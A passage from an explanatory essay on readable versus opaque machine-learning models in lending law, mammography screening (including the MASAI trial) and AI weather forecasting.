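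The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and the LIME curves reproduced 54%. LIME's figure rose to 76% when Selbæk and Hammer rescaled its curves, so much of the shortfall came from LIME understating the size of the effects. They also measured how well each method predicted the real outcomes in the yes-or-no tasks.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
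| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves added up | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| LIME curves added up | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves alone predicted nearly as well as the black boxes they came from, which counts against the idea that post hoc explanations are mostly fiction. But the results also weaken the case for using such explanations in lending. A lender that describes its black box to applicants as a sum of separate effects could have fitted that kind of model instead, with an AUC of 0.900, and its reasons would then have been exactly right. Selbæk and Hammer point out that the explanation and the simpler model both leave out how the inputs act in combination. The black box's AUC advantage of 0.017 comes from using those combinations, so applicants would never hear about the part of the model that makes it more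 accurate. An advantage of that size would mean ranking about 170 more pairs correctly out of every 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower.

The study's 13 datasets include wine quality, spam and heart disease, but no loans, because Selbæk and Hammer excluded a well-known credit dataset that had too many yes-or-no columns for their method. The opaque methods had no advantage on FICO's data. The study's additive model also lacked pair terms like those in the pneumonia model, and including them might have narrowed the gap. Averaging SHAP values into curves discards detail, so the 80% figure doesn't show how accurate SHAP is for a single applicant, whose values always add up to the prediction.

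### What the law requires

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants how to ask for them. It is not enough to state that the applicant fell short of the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant might therefore receive a notice that lists a recent missed payment and a high balance, but not how much each one mattered.

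Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average applicant's. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP does the same calculation, since it multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A black box has no table of points, so the lender has to choose an explanation method, and that choice can affect which reasons come first.

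A readable model can still produce an unhelpful notice. For one applicant with a 95.2% predicted risk, the Duke program listed the four most important factors. The third and fourth were the same reason with different cutoffs, an average account age of 48 months or less and one of 69 months or less.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending in the US, applied these rules to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that post hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must still be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In a second circular, it told lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real one.

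The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) reports that the circular on sample forms was part of the same withdrawal. The decision may not be final, because the bureau was still reviewing all its guidance, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer officially tells them that a model's complexity is no excuse.

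European law has moved towards requiring explanations of automated credit decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The ruling contradicts a 2017 argument by Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

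The ruling requires a concise and intelligible explanation, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, in which the company tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling applies to automated decisions, but the Court had decided in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

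Rudin had complained that European law did not make clear whether explanations must be faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" suggest that they must, though the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a separate chapter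 from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so refused borrowers probably can't rely on it before then.

These laws require lenders to give true reasons, but none of them requires a readable model. In the EU, publishing one may not even be enough, because a customer may not understand a formula that an analyst can read. However, a readable model lets a lender prove that its reasons are true by redoing the calculation.

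### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin wants lawmakers to go further. Her stronger proposal, described earlier, would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She suggests treating the sale of a black box as a form of false advertising if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would let organisations introduce black boxes but make them report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Organisations would then have to try building a readable model, and customers and regulators could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy justified its opacity.

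Companies have a financial reason to resist readable models. Chen and colleagues wondered whether FICO would want to release one, since a "secret sauce" might be worth more to it. They suspected that their entry served FICO's customers better than FICO. Rudin concedes that if the stronger rule applied too broadly, companies might stop working on problems where machine learning could help. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public. This might suit courts and hospitals, which serve the public and could share a model, but it is less clear who would pay a bank to give its lending model to competitors.

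Readable models also take more work. Rudin acknowledges that building them is computationally difficult and that many organisations have no one trained to do it. She answers that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That is plausible for a national credit agency but less so for a small lender.

Another common objection is that applicants could manipulate a formula they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person becomes a safer borrower. Paying bills on time meets that standard. But scores also rely on correlations, and someone who opens two extra accounts because the formula rewards having five is no more likely to repay than before. A lender could remove such inputs and lose some accuracy, or keep them and accept some manipulation.

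Both mandates also depend on a fair comparison. In the FICO results, the leading methods differed by less than the normal variation between test sets, so a regulator would have to decide how large a difference counts as real. Someone would also have to define "readable". Under the stronger mandate, a company can rarely prove that no equally good readable model exists, only that it has not found one.

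The weaker rule avoids the need for such proof, but it leaves the comparison to the organisation that wants to use the black box. With the FICO data, for example, a lender could report an AUC of 0.782 for XGBoost and 0.771 for logistic regression, both on the original columns, and claim that readability reduces accuracy. Both figures would be accurate, but the claim would be misleading because a readable model reaches 0.806, and the lender would have had no reason to look for it. Outside researchers found that model because FICO gave them the data. A reporting rule would be much more informative if it required organisations to give outside researchers their data too, although lenders would first have to protect their customers' privacy.

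## Reading mammograms

Each column in FICO's credit data means something on its own, so people could build readable models from the columns. A mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has millions of pixels, none of which means anything by itself. If the woman stands slightly further to the left, almost every pixel changes but the diagnosis does not, so an additive model with one curve per pixel would be useless. A program first has to find larger patterns, such as the edge of a lump, which either people specify or a network learns.

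Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms to find cancers early. A missed cancer may grow until it causes symptoms, while a false alarm leads to further tests, and sometimes a biopsy, for a healthy woman. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) examine every mammogram. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

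### Features that programmers chose

The first widely used programs relied on hand-written knowledge. They typically used hand-designed features to mark places that looked different from normal tissue, and the radiologist decided whether a mark mattered, as *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* explains. For a lump, the features might describe its shape and the sharpness of its edge. *A New Computer-Aided Diagnosis System with Modified Genetic Feature Selection* describes a research program that fed 17 such measurements into a decision tree and correctly classified about 94% of 1,553 lumps as benign or malignant. People could read a program like that, but the commercial products were proprietary, so users could see the marks but not the calculation.

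US regulators approved this kind of computer-aided detection in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It cost over $400 million a year. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the reading catches, was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was lower with the software, possibly because they paid less attention to places it had not marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this last result because it comes from a subgroup and the software was not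 assigned at random.

The number of false marks may have been as much of a problem as the features. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic estimate, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of marks may well dismiss the one on a real cancer.

The older, hand-designed software did better in an English randomised trial of 31,057 women (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*). One radiologist with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, compared with 199 for two radiologists without it, but recalled slightly more women for further tests (3.9% against 3.4%). The software could apparently replace a second reader, even though it added nothing in the US, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

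Current programs use convolutional neural networks, which slide a small window of weights across the image to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. Later layers combine small patterns into larger ones. According to *Revolutionizing Breast Cancer Detection With Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the main difference from older software is that training, rather than the programmer, determines which features indicate cancer. *A Hybrid Workflow of Residual Convolutional Transformer Encoder for Breast Cancer Classification* reports a direct comparison by Kooi and colleagues in which a network reached an AUC of 0.929 and a program with hand-designed features reached 0.91. The gap is fairly small, and we can't infer from it how either program would affect a radiologist's decisions.

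### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on that question comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden. It tested Transpara 1.7, a commercial deep-learning program. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that the manufacturer developed the program with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had overlooked a visible cancer.

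Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without the program. In the other group, the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious places. Radiologists were told to look at the images without the marks first, and to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

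*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. The trial's latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate of interval cancers was the trial's main outcome because they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The numbers of false alarms and interval cancers in the table were calculated from the published totals and rates.

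| | With the program | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the program found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with the program, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its target, but it did not establish that the program reduced interval cancers.

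The two groups in the table should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet the program's group had 76 more at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Standard reading would probably have found some of the other 65 at the next round. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have harmed the woman but still count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues' findings are somewhat reassuring, because the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

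AI-supported reading has also found more cancers outside Sweden. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two non-randomised studies in which it found 17% and 18% more.

In the MASAI trial, an opaque program succeeded working alongside a radiologist. Nobody relied on the program alone, and the trial compared it with a second radiologist, not a readable program.

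### Networks that compare parts of images

Rudin and her collaborators have tried to build readable programs for images. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the prototype network in *This Looks Like That* (2019), using photographs of 200 bird species. Its early layers work like those of any other image network. They turn the photograph into a coarse grid and describe each cell with a list of numbers. The network also stores a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same kind, each taken from one part of a training image, such as the wing of a particular bird. For each prototype, the network finds the most similar part of the new image. If *d* is the distance between the two lists of numbers, the similarity is

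*s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*))

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With *ε* = 0.0001, a close match with *d*² = 0.01 scores 4.6 and a poor match with *d*² = 1 scores 0.7. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. A reader can see which training images counted, which part of the new image resembled them, and how many points each resemblance contributed. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same early layers.

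Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues adapted the method to lumps in mammograms in *A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography* (2021). Radiologists look closely at the edge of a lump, because a smooth edge suggests that it is benign and a spiky one suggests cancer. The prototypes are therefore examples of different kinds of edge, and the network uses its edge scores to estimate whether the lump is malignant. Radiologists also marked the relevant part of some training images, and the fitting procedure penalised the network for relying on anything else. The network classified edges as accurately as an opaque one trained on the same data. But the dataset had only 1,136 images from 484 patients, and a radiologist had already located each lump, whereas the program in MASAI had to search whole mammograms, most of which showed no cancer.

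Prototype networks are also less readable than they look, because the early layers determine which parts count as similar and nobody can follow how. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed that a network's similarity scores changed substantially when they altered photographs in ways a person would barely notice, sometimes just through ordinary image compression. A radiologist who sees two spiky edges side by side may assume that the network matched them because of the spikes, when it actually responded to something else. TabICL's weighted list of past patients had the same weakness.

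### Comparing the left and right breast

AsymMirai is a simplified version of Mirai, an opaque network that Yala, Mikhael and colleagues presented in *Toward Robust Mammography-Based Models for Breast Cancer Risk* (2021). Mirai uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years, which is a different task from that of the program in MASAI.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues suspected in *AsymMirai* (2024) that Mirai relied heavily on differences between a woman's two breasts. Radiologists also look for such differences, because the breasts are usually roughly symmetrical and a tumour normally starts in one of them. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers, which describe each part of the image in numbers, and discards the complicated later ones. It mirrors the image of one breast to line it up with the other, measures how much the descriptions differ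 at each place, and bases the risk score on the places with the largest differences. A radiologist can see where those places are and disregard the score if, for example, the difference comes from an old surgical scar.

The researchers tested both models on 210,067 mammogram examinations of 81,824 patients from Emory University's breast imaging collection. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. Both differences were statistically significant. These 0.05 gaps are larger than those in the pneumonia, rearrest or FICO comparisons, where the best readable models roughly matched the opaque ones.

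Donnelly and colleagues conclude that asymmetry is a key to how Mirai works. The correlation between AsymMirai's and Mirai's one-year risk scores was about 0.68, so asymmetry leaves a little over half of the variation in Mirai's scores unexplained. AsymMirai also shows only where the breasts differ. Its early layers determine what counts as a difference, and they are as opaque as they were in Mirai. Neither AsymMirai nor a prototype network is a white box by the definition used here.

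### London's argument for measured accuracy

If readable programs for images are only partly readable and sometimes less accurate, hospitals need to know whether they can responsibly use opaque ones. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that they can. He starts from the expectation that experts should be able to explain their recommendations. This is reasonable for a structural engineer, who knows the loads on a bridge and the strength of its materials well enough to calculate whether it will stand. The engineer's explanation is therefore good evidence that the recommendation is right.

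Medicine is different, according to London, because doctors know much less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but why it works is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors had better grounds for believing that the drug worked than for any theory of why.

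Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. By the time clinical trials showed that this was wrong, many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a theory behind it.

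Doctors' judgement is opaque too, as Clancey and his colleagues found when they asked physicians to justify the rules they followed. A radiologist can explain afterwards why a shadow looked suspicious, but those reasons may not be what led to the decision. A hospital that rejects a program because nobody can follow its computation would often replace it with a person whose reasoning is also opaque and whose error rate is harder to measure.

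London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because it is readable puts patients at risk without a proven benefit. He argues that regulators should approve a model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition, rather than trust black boxes in general. Developers, he says, should test the model on data from varied settings and then in trials against normal care, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

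MASAI comes close to what London asks for, and the table gives his argument some support. If a hospital switched to a readable program that found 5% fewer of the 338 cancers, about 17 women would have a missed cancer that the opaque program would have helped to find. However, his argument depends on the readable program being less accurate, so it doesn't conflict with Rudin's proposed rule for models of equal accuracy.

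### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, offer a more general account of when people may trust a program they cannot follow. Reliabilism is the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone can know the time from a watch without knowing how the watch works. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to computer programs, and lists four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

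- its developers have checked that the code does what they intended and that its results match known cases
- small changes in the inputs or assumptions do not upset the results
- this program and similar ones have a record of success and failure in use
- experts in the field had a part in building it and in judging its results

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can justify trusting a program. If a hospital uses a second program to explain the first, it needs a reason to trust the second, and the same problem repeats with each further program. At some point the hospital has to rely on something because it works. This is a good argument against post hoc methods, because someone has to establish separately that their explanations match what the first program does, but it is weaker against a short rule list, which a person can check without a second program.

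They distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A program may be reliable enough for a doctor to believe that a lump is probably malignant, but whether to operate also depends on the patient's age, her other illnesses and what she wants.

Reliabilism faces the generality problem, because a process is reliable or unreliable only under some description. In MASAI, the process might be described as "Transpara", "Transpara 1.7", or "Transpara 1.7 on one manufacturer's X-ray machines, with these 16 radiologists". The trial directly shows reliability under the last description. To extend the result to another hospital, someone has to judge which features of the Swedish setting mattered, and an opaque program provides little evidence for that judgment.

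### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on images from three US institutions. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data.

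The networks had learned to identify the hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the small metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left and right. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34% of the images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health. Sorting the combined images by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. A network trained on both collections reached 0.93 on new images from the same two places but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University, where this shortcut didn't help. The word "portable", mentioned earlier, was a similar shortcut within a hospital, because staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department.

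Defenders of black boxes can fairly say that measurement exposed this fault, since the researchers found the drop in accuracy by testing on another hospital's images, as London recommends. But they needed to look inside the network to find the cause. They made heat maps of the image areas that had influenced it, and some of these highlighted the metal markers. In a prototype network, a stored image part showing a metal marker would have been an obvious warning before anyone tested the network elsewhere.

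Hospitals do not always run the outside tests that would catch such faults. Sánchez describes a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was already in use when independent researchers measured its AUC at 0.63, a poor result that routine use had not revealed.

### A drug stays the same

London's comparison with drugs is weak in one respect. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital and every year, but the images a model receives can change when a hospital buys new X-ray machines or updates its image-processing software, even if the model's weights stay fixed. Every woman in MASAI had her mammogram on the same type of machine.

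Companies also change the models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with the newer version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update seems to be an improvement, but it is not the program that the Swedish researchers tested. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women with two years of follow-up for every new version would take longer than most versions stay in use.

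The difference from drugs is one of degree, since antibiotics also lose their effect as bacteria evolve, and doctors have to monitor resistance. Hospitals can similarly monitor a model. If the share of mammograms scoring 10 fell from 10% to 5% after a change of machine, staff would notice that half as many women were getting a second reader, without needing to understand the network. They would find it much harder to notice if the model gave the top score to the right number of women but to the wrong ones, because interval cancers are rare and take up to two years to appear.

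Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London. They accept that developers must test models on real outcomes, but argue that being able to find the cause of an error makes models much quicker and cheaper to correct than drugs. They also ask who is to blame when a model harms a patient. A doctor who follows a faulty recommendation to send someone home bears part of the blame if she could read the model's reasoning, because she should have seen the fault. If she could not read it, more of the blame falls on the developers and on those who tested the model. A readable model thus gives doctors more control but also more liability, a trade-off some of them may not welcome.

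### What a trial can and cannot detect

Unlike tests on stored images, a randomised trial measures the effect of the whole procedure, including how people respond to the program. The older detection software performed well in the laboratory, and its problems appeared only when radiologists used it. Sánchez reports experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when a program gave them wrong advice or missed a cancer. If this happened in MASAI, the results already include its effect, and screening with the program still did better. MASAI's design also partly protects against the fault that Zech and colleagues found, because the trial used only one type of machine and recognising the equipment could not have helped the network.

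Trials are much worse at detecting rare failures. Suppose the program missed every cancer in women with an unusual implant that one woman in 1,000 has. About 53 women in the program's group would have had the implant. About eight in 1,000 women in that group had a cancer found at screening or soon after, so we would expect 0.4 cancers among those 53. The failure would not have been visible even in a trial of more than 100,000 people.

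A trial can also miss differences between larger groups if nobody records who belongs to them. Lång and colleagues did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so MASAI cannot show whether the program works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Yoon and colleagues mention a health insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans, that was biased against Black patients. Outside researchers discovered the bias by analysing a large, detailed dataset, and Yoon and colleagues believe access to the algorithm's reasoning would have made this considerably easier.

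A trial also cannot show why a procedure succeeded. In MASAI, the benefit may have come from the marks on the images, from giving the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists, or from the instruction to recall the top 1%. A simpler, more readable program might achieve much of this benefit, particularly if most of the benefit comes from deciding which mammograms need a second reader. Researchers could test this by adding a third group to a future trial and having the radiologists in that group use a program such as a prototype network.

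## Forecasting the weather

People can write down equations for most of what matters in the weather, which nobody can do for diagnosis from the pixels of a mammogram. Physicists worked out the equations for moving air in the nineteenth century, and forecasters have solved them by computer since the 1950s. A black box for weather therefore has to compete with a method that rests on human knowledge and already works well.

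The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of method. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is widely considered the leading physical model. Since 2025 the centre has run a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside it.

### How a physical forecast works

The IFS starts from an estimate of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only part of this, so the centre uses a method called data assimilation. This method corrects the previous short forecast towards the new measurements, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.

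Suppose the previous forecast predicts 15°C for a town, with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer there reads 17°C, with a typical error of 0.5°C. The weights depend on the squares of the errors, so the thermometer gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the best estimate is 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 16.6°C. Meteorologists call the finished estimate for the whole globe an analysis.

The program then applies the laws of physics. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and rising air expands and cools. The equations give rates of change, which the computer uses to calculate how conditions change over a short time step. In a simplified example, the grid points are 9 km apart, the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second, and the air at the next point to the west is 3°C colder. In five minutes the air moves 3 km, a third of the distance, so the temperature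 falls by about 1°C. The computer does this for every quantity at every point and then moves to the next time step.

Some processes are too small for the grid. The rising air in a thunderstorm may be only a kilometre or two across, so the program uses formulas, called parametrizations, to estimate the storm's rain and heat from average conditions nearby. Researchers base these formulas on physics but tune some of the numbers by hand, and they keep revising the formulas. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced new ones for thunderstorms and clouds because the old ones left too much heavy rain stuck in one place (ECMWF, 2026).

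This method relies on hand-written knowledge, but it is complex. A grid with 9 km spacing divides the globe into about six million columns of air, each with more than a hundred levels. A specialist can read any equation in the program and trace any step, but nobody could follow a whole forecast.

A readable program's mistakes can also be hard to explain. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that when a heatwave hit France on 30 April 2025, the IFS predicted temperatures that were too low even a day ahead. The learned model's forecast was more accurate. The centre's scientists were still investigating why the IFS had underestimated this heatwave and other warm spells that season.

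### Learning the next state from the last one

A learned weather model replaces these equations with a neural network. Google DeepMind trained one such model, GraphCast, on decades of past weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Its prediction then serves as the current state for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

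AIFS also feeds its own predictions back in to forecast further ahead. One part of the network compresses the global state onto a coarser internal grid, a second combines information from different places, and a third converts the result back into weather variables. The version that Lang and Magnusson describe has 229 million adjustable parameters and a grid spacing of about 30 km, and it contains no equations of motion.

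The way developers score a model in training affects how it predicts extremes. Suppose a town will reach either 30°C or 40°C tomorrow, with equal probability. If a model must predict a single temperature and its penalty is the square of its error, its best prediction is 35°C. The penalty is then always 25, whereas predicting 40°C would give a penalty of 0 or 100, an average of 50. Models trained this way therefore produce forecasts that are too smooth, with few extremes.

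Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possibilities. Physical forecasters have done this for decades by starting the program from slightly different conditions. For some learned ensembles, the training penalty is

penalty = (average distance from members to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

Meteorologists call this the continuous ranked probability score. If the town reaches 40°C, an ensemble of 30°C and 40°C is off by 5°C on average. Its members also differ by 5°C on average, counting each member's zero difference from itself. Subtracting half of that difference gives a penalty of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. An ensemble with both members at 35°C gets a penalty of 5, so the score gives a lower penalty to the model that represents both possibilities.

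### Skill, cost and operational status

ECMWF put its single-forecast version of AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both versions are more accurate than their physical counterparts for most quantities, with errors typically 5–15% lower several days ahead. For rain, the gain is half a day to a day, so a five-day AIFS forecast is about as accurate as a physical forecast for four to four and a half days ahead.

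AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but generally worse at predicting how strong they will be, because it makes them too weak. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on parts of the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles underestimated the peak rainfall, AIFS by more. Lang and Magnusson suggest that its coarser grid was one likely reason.

A learned forecast runs on a single graphics processor in less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. ECMWF (2025) puts the energy use at about a thousandth of a physical forecast's.

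The centre still runs the IFS alongside the learned system, and upgraded both on 12 May 2026. The learned system now also forecasts waves. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of the upgraded IFS.

For ordinary weather, choosing the readable method over the opaque one would make forecasts less accurate. The 5–15% gap is clearer than any difference in the pneumonia, rearrest or FICO comparisons, even though the readable method here draws on some of the best-tested knowledge in science.

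### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts the rarest events, which kill the most people. Physical equations should still hold in a storm stronger than any on record, but a network may not have learned anything that applies to it.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by changing the data a network learned from. They trained three versions of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, on weather records from 1979 to 2015. The first version learned from all the records. For the second, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Low pressure at the centre means a strong storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For the third, a control, they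 removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested them all on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The full and control versions predicted these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The version without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started after a cyclone's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken. All its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 mph in a day, began with the storm weakening, and nothing in the output indicated that they were unreliable. Yet all three versions scored about the same on global weather and on weaker cyclones, so someone who compared only their average scores would have had no reason to prefer one.

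Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model without strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions could still predict some intense cyclones in that basin, which suggests that they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them.

The networks also broke a known physical law. Above the lowest layer of a cyclone, the inward push of pressure should balance the outward effects of rotation:

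*g* × (slope of the pressure surface) = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *g* is gravity, *V* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre, and *f* depends on the Earth's rotation. In the tropics, with a wind of 50 metres a second 50 km from the centre, a surface of constant pressure should rise by about 5 metres for every kilometre outwards. In the FourCastNet forecasts, this balance did not hold within about 200 km of the centre. But it did not hold in the full version either, which predicted the storms reasonably well, so this can't by itself explain why the other version failed.

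Learned models may also have trouble with storms that take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, a 2025 paper, found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall but worse on rare storms that turned suddenly.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real record-breaking weather instead of altering the training data. For each place and calendar month, they identified the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, then searched 2020 for values beyond those limits. Over land, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. They compared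 GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from the IFS.

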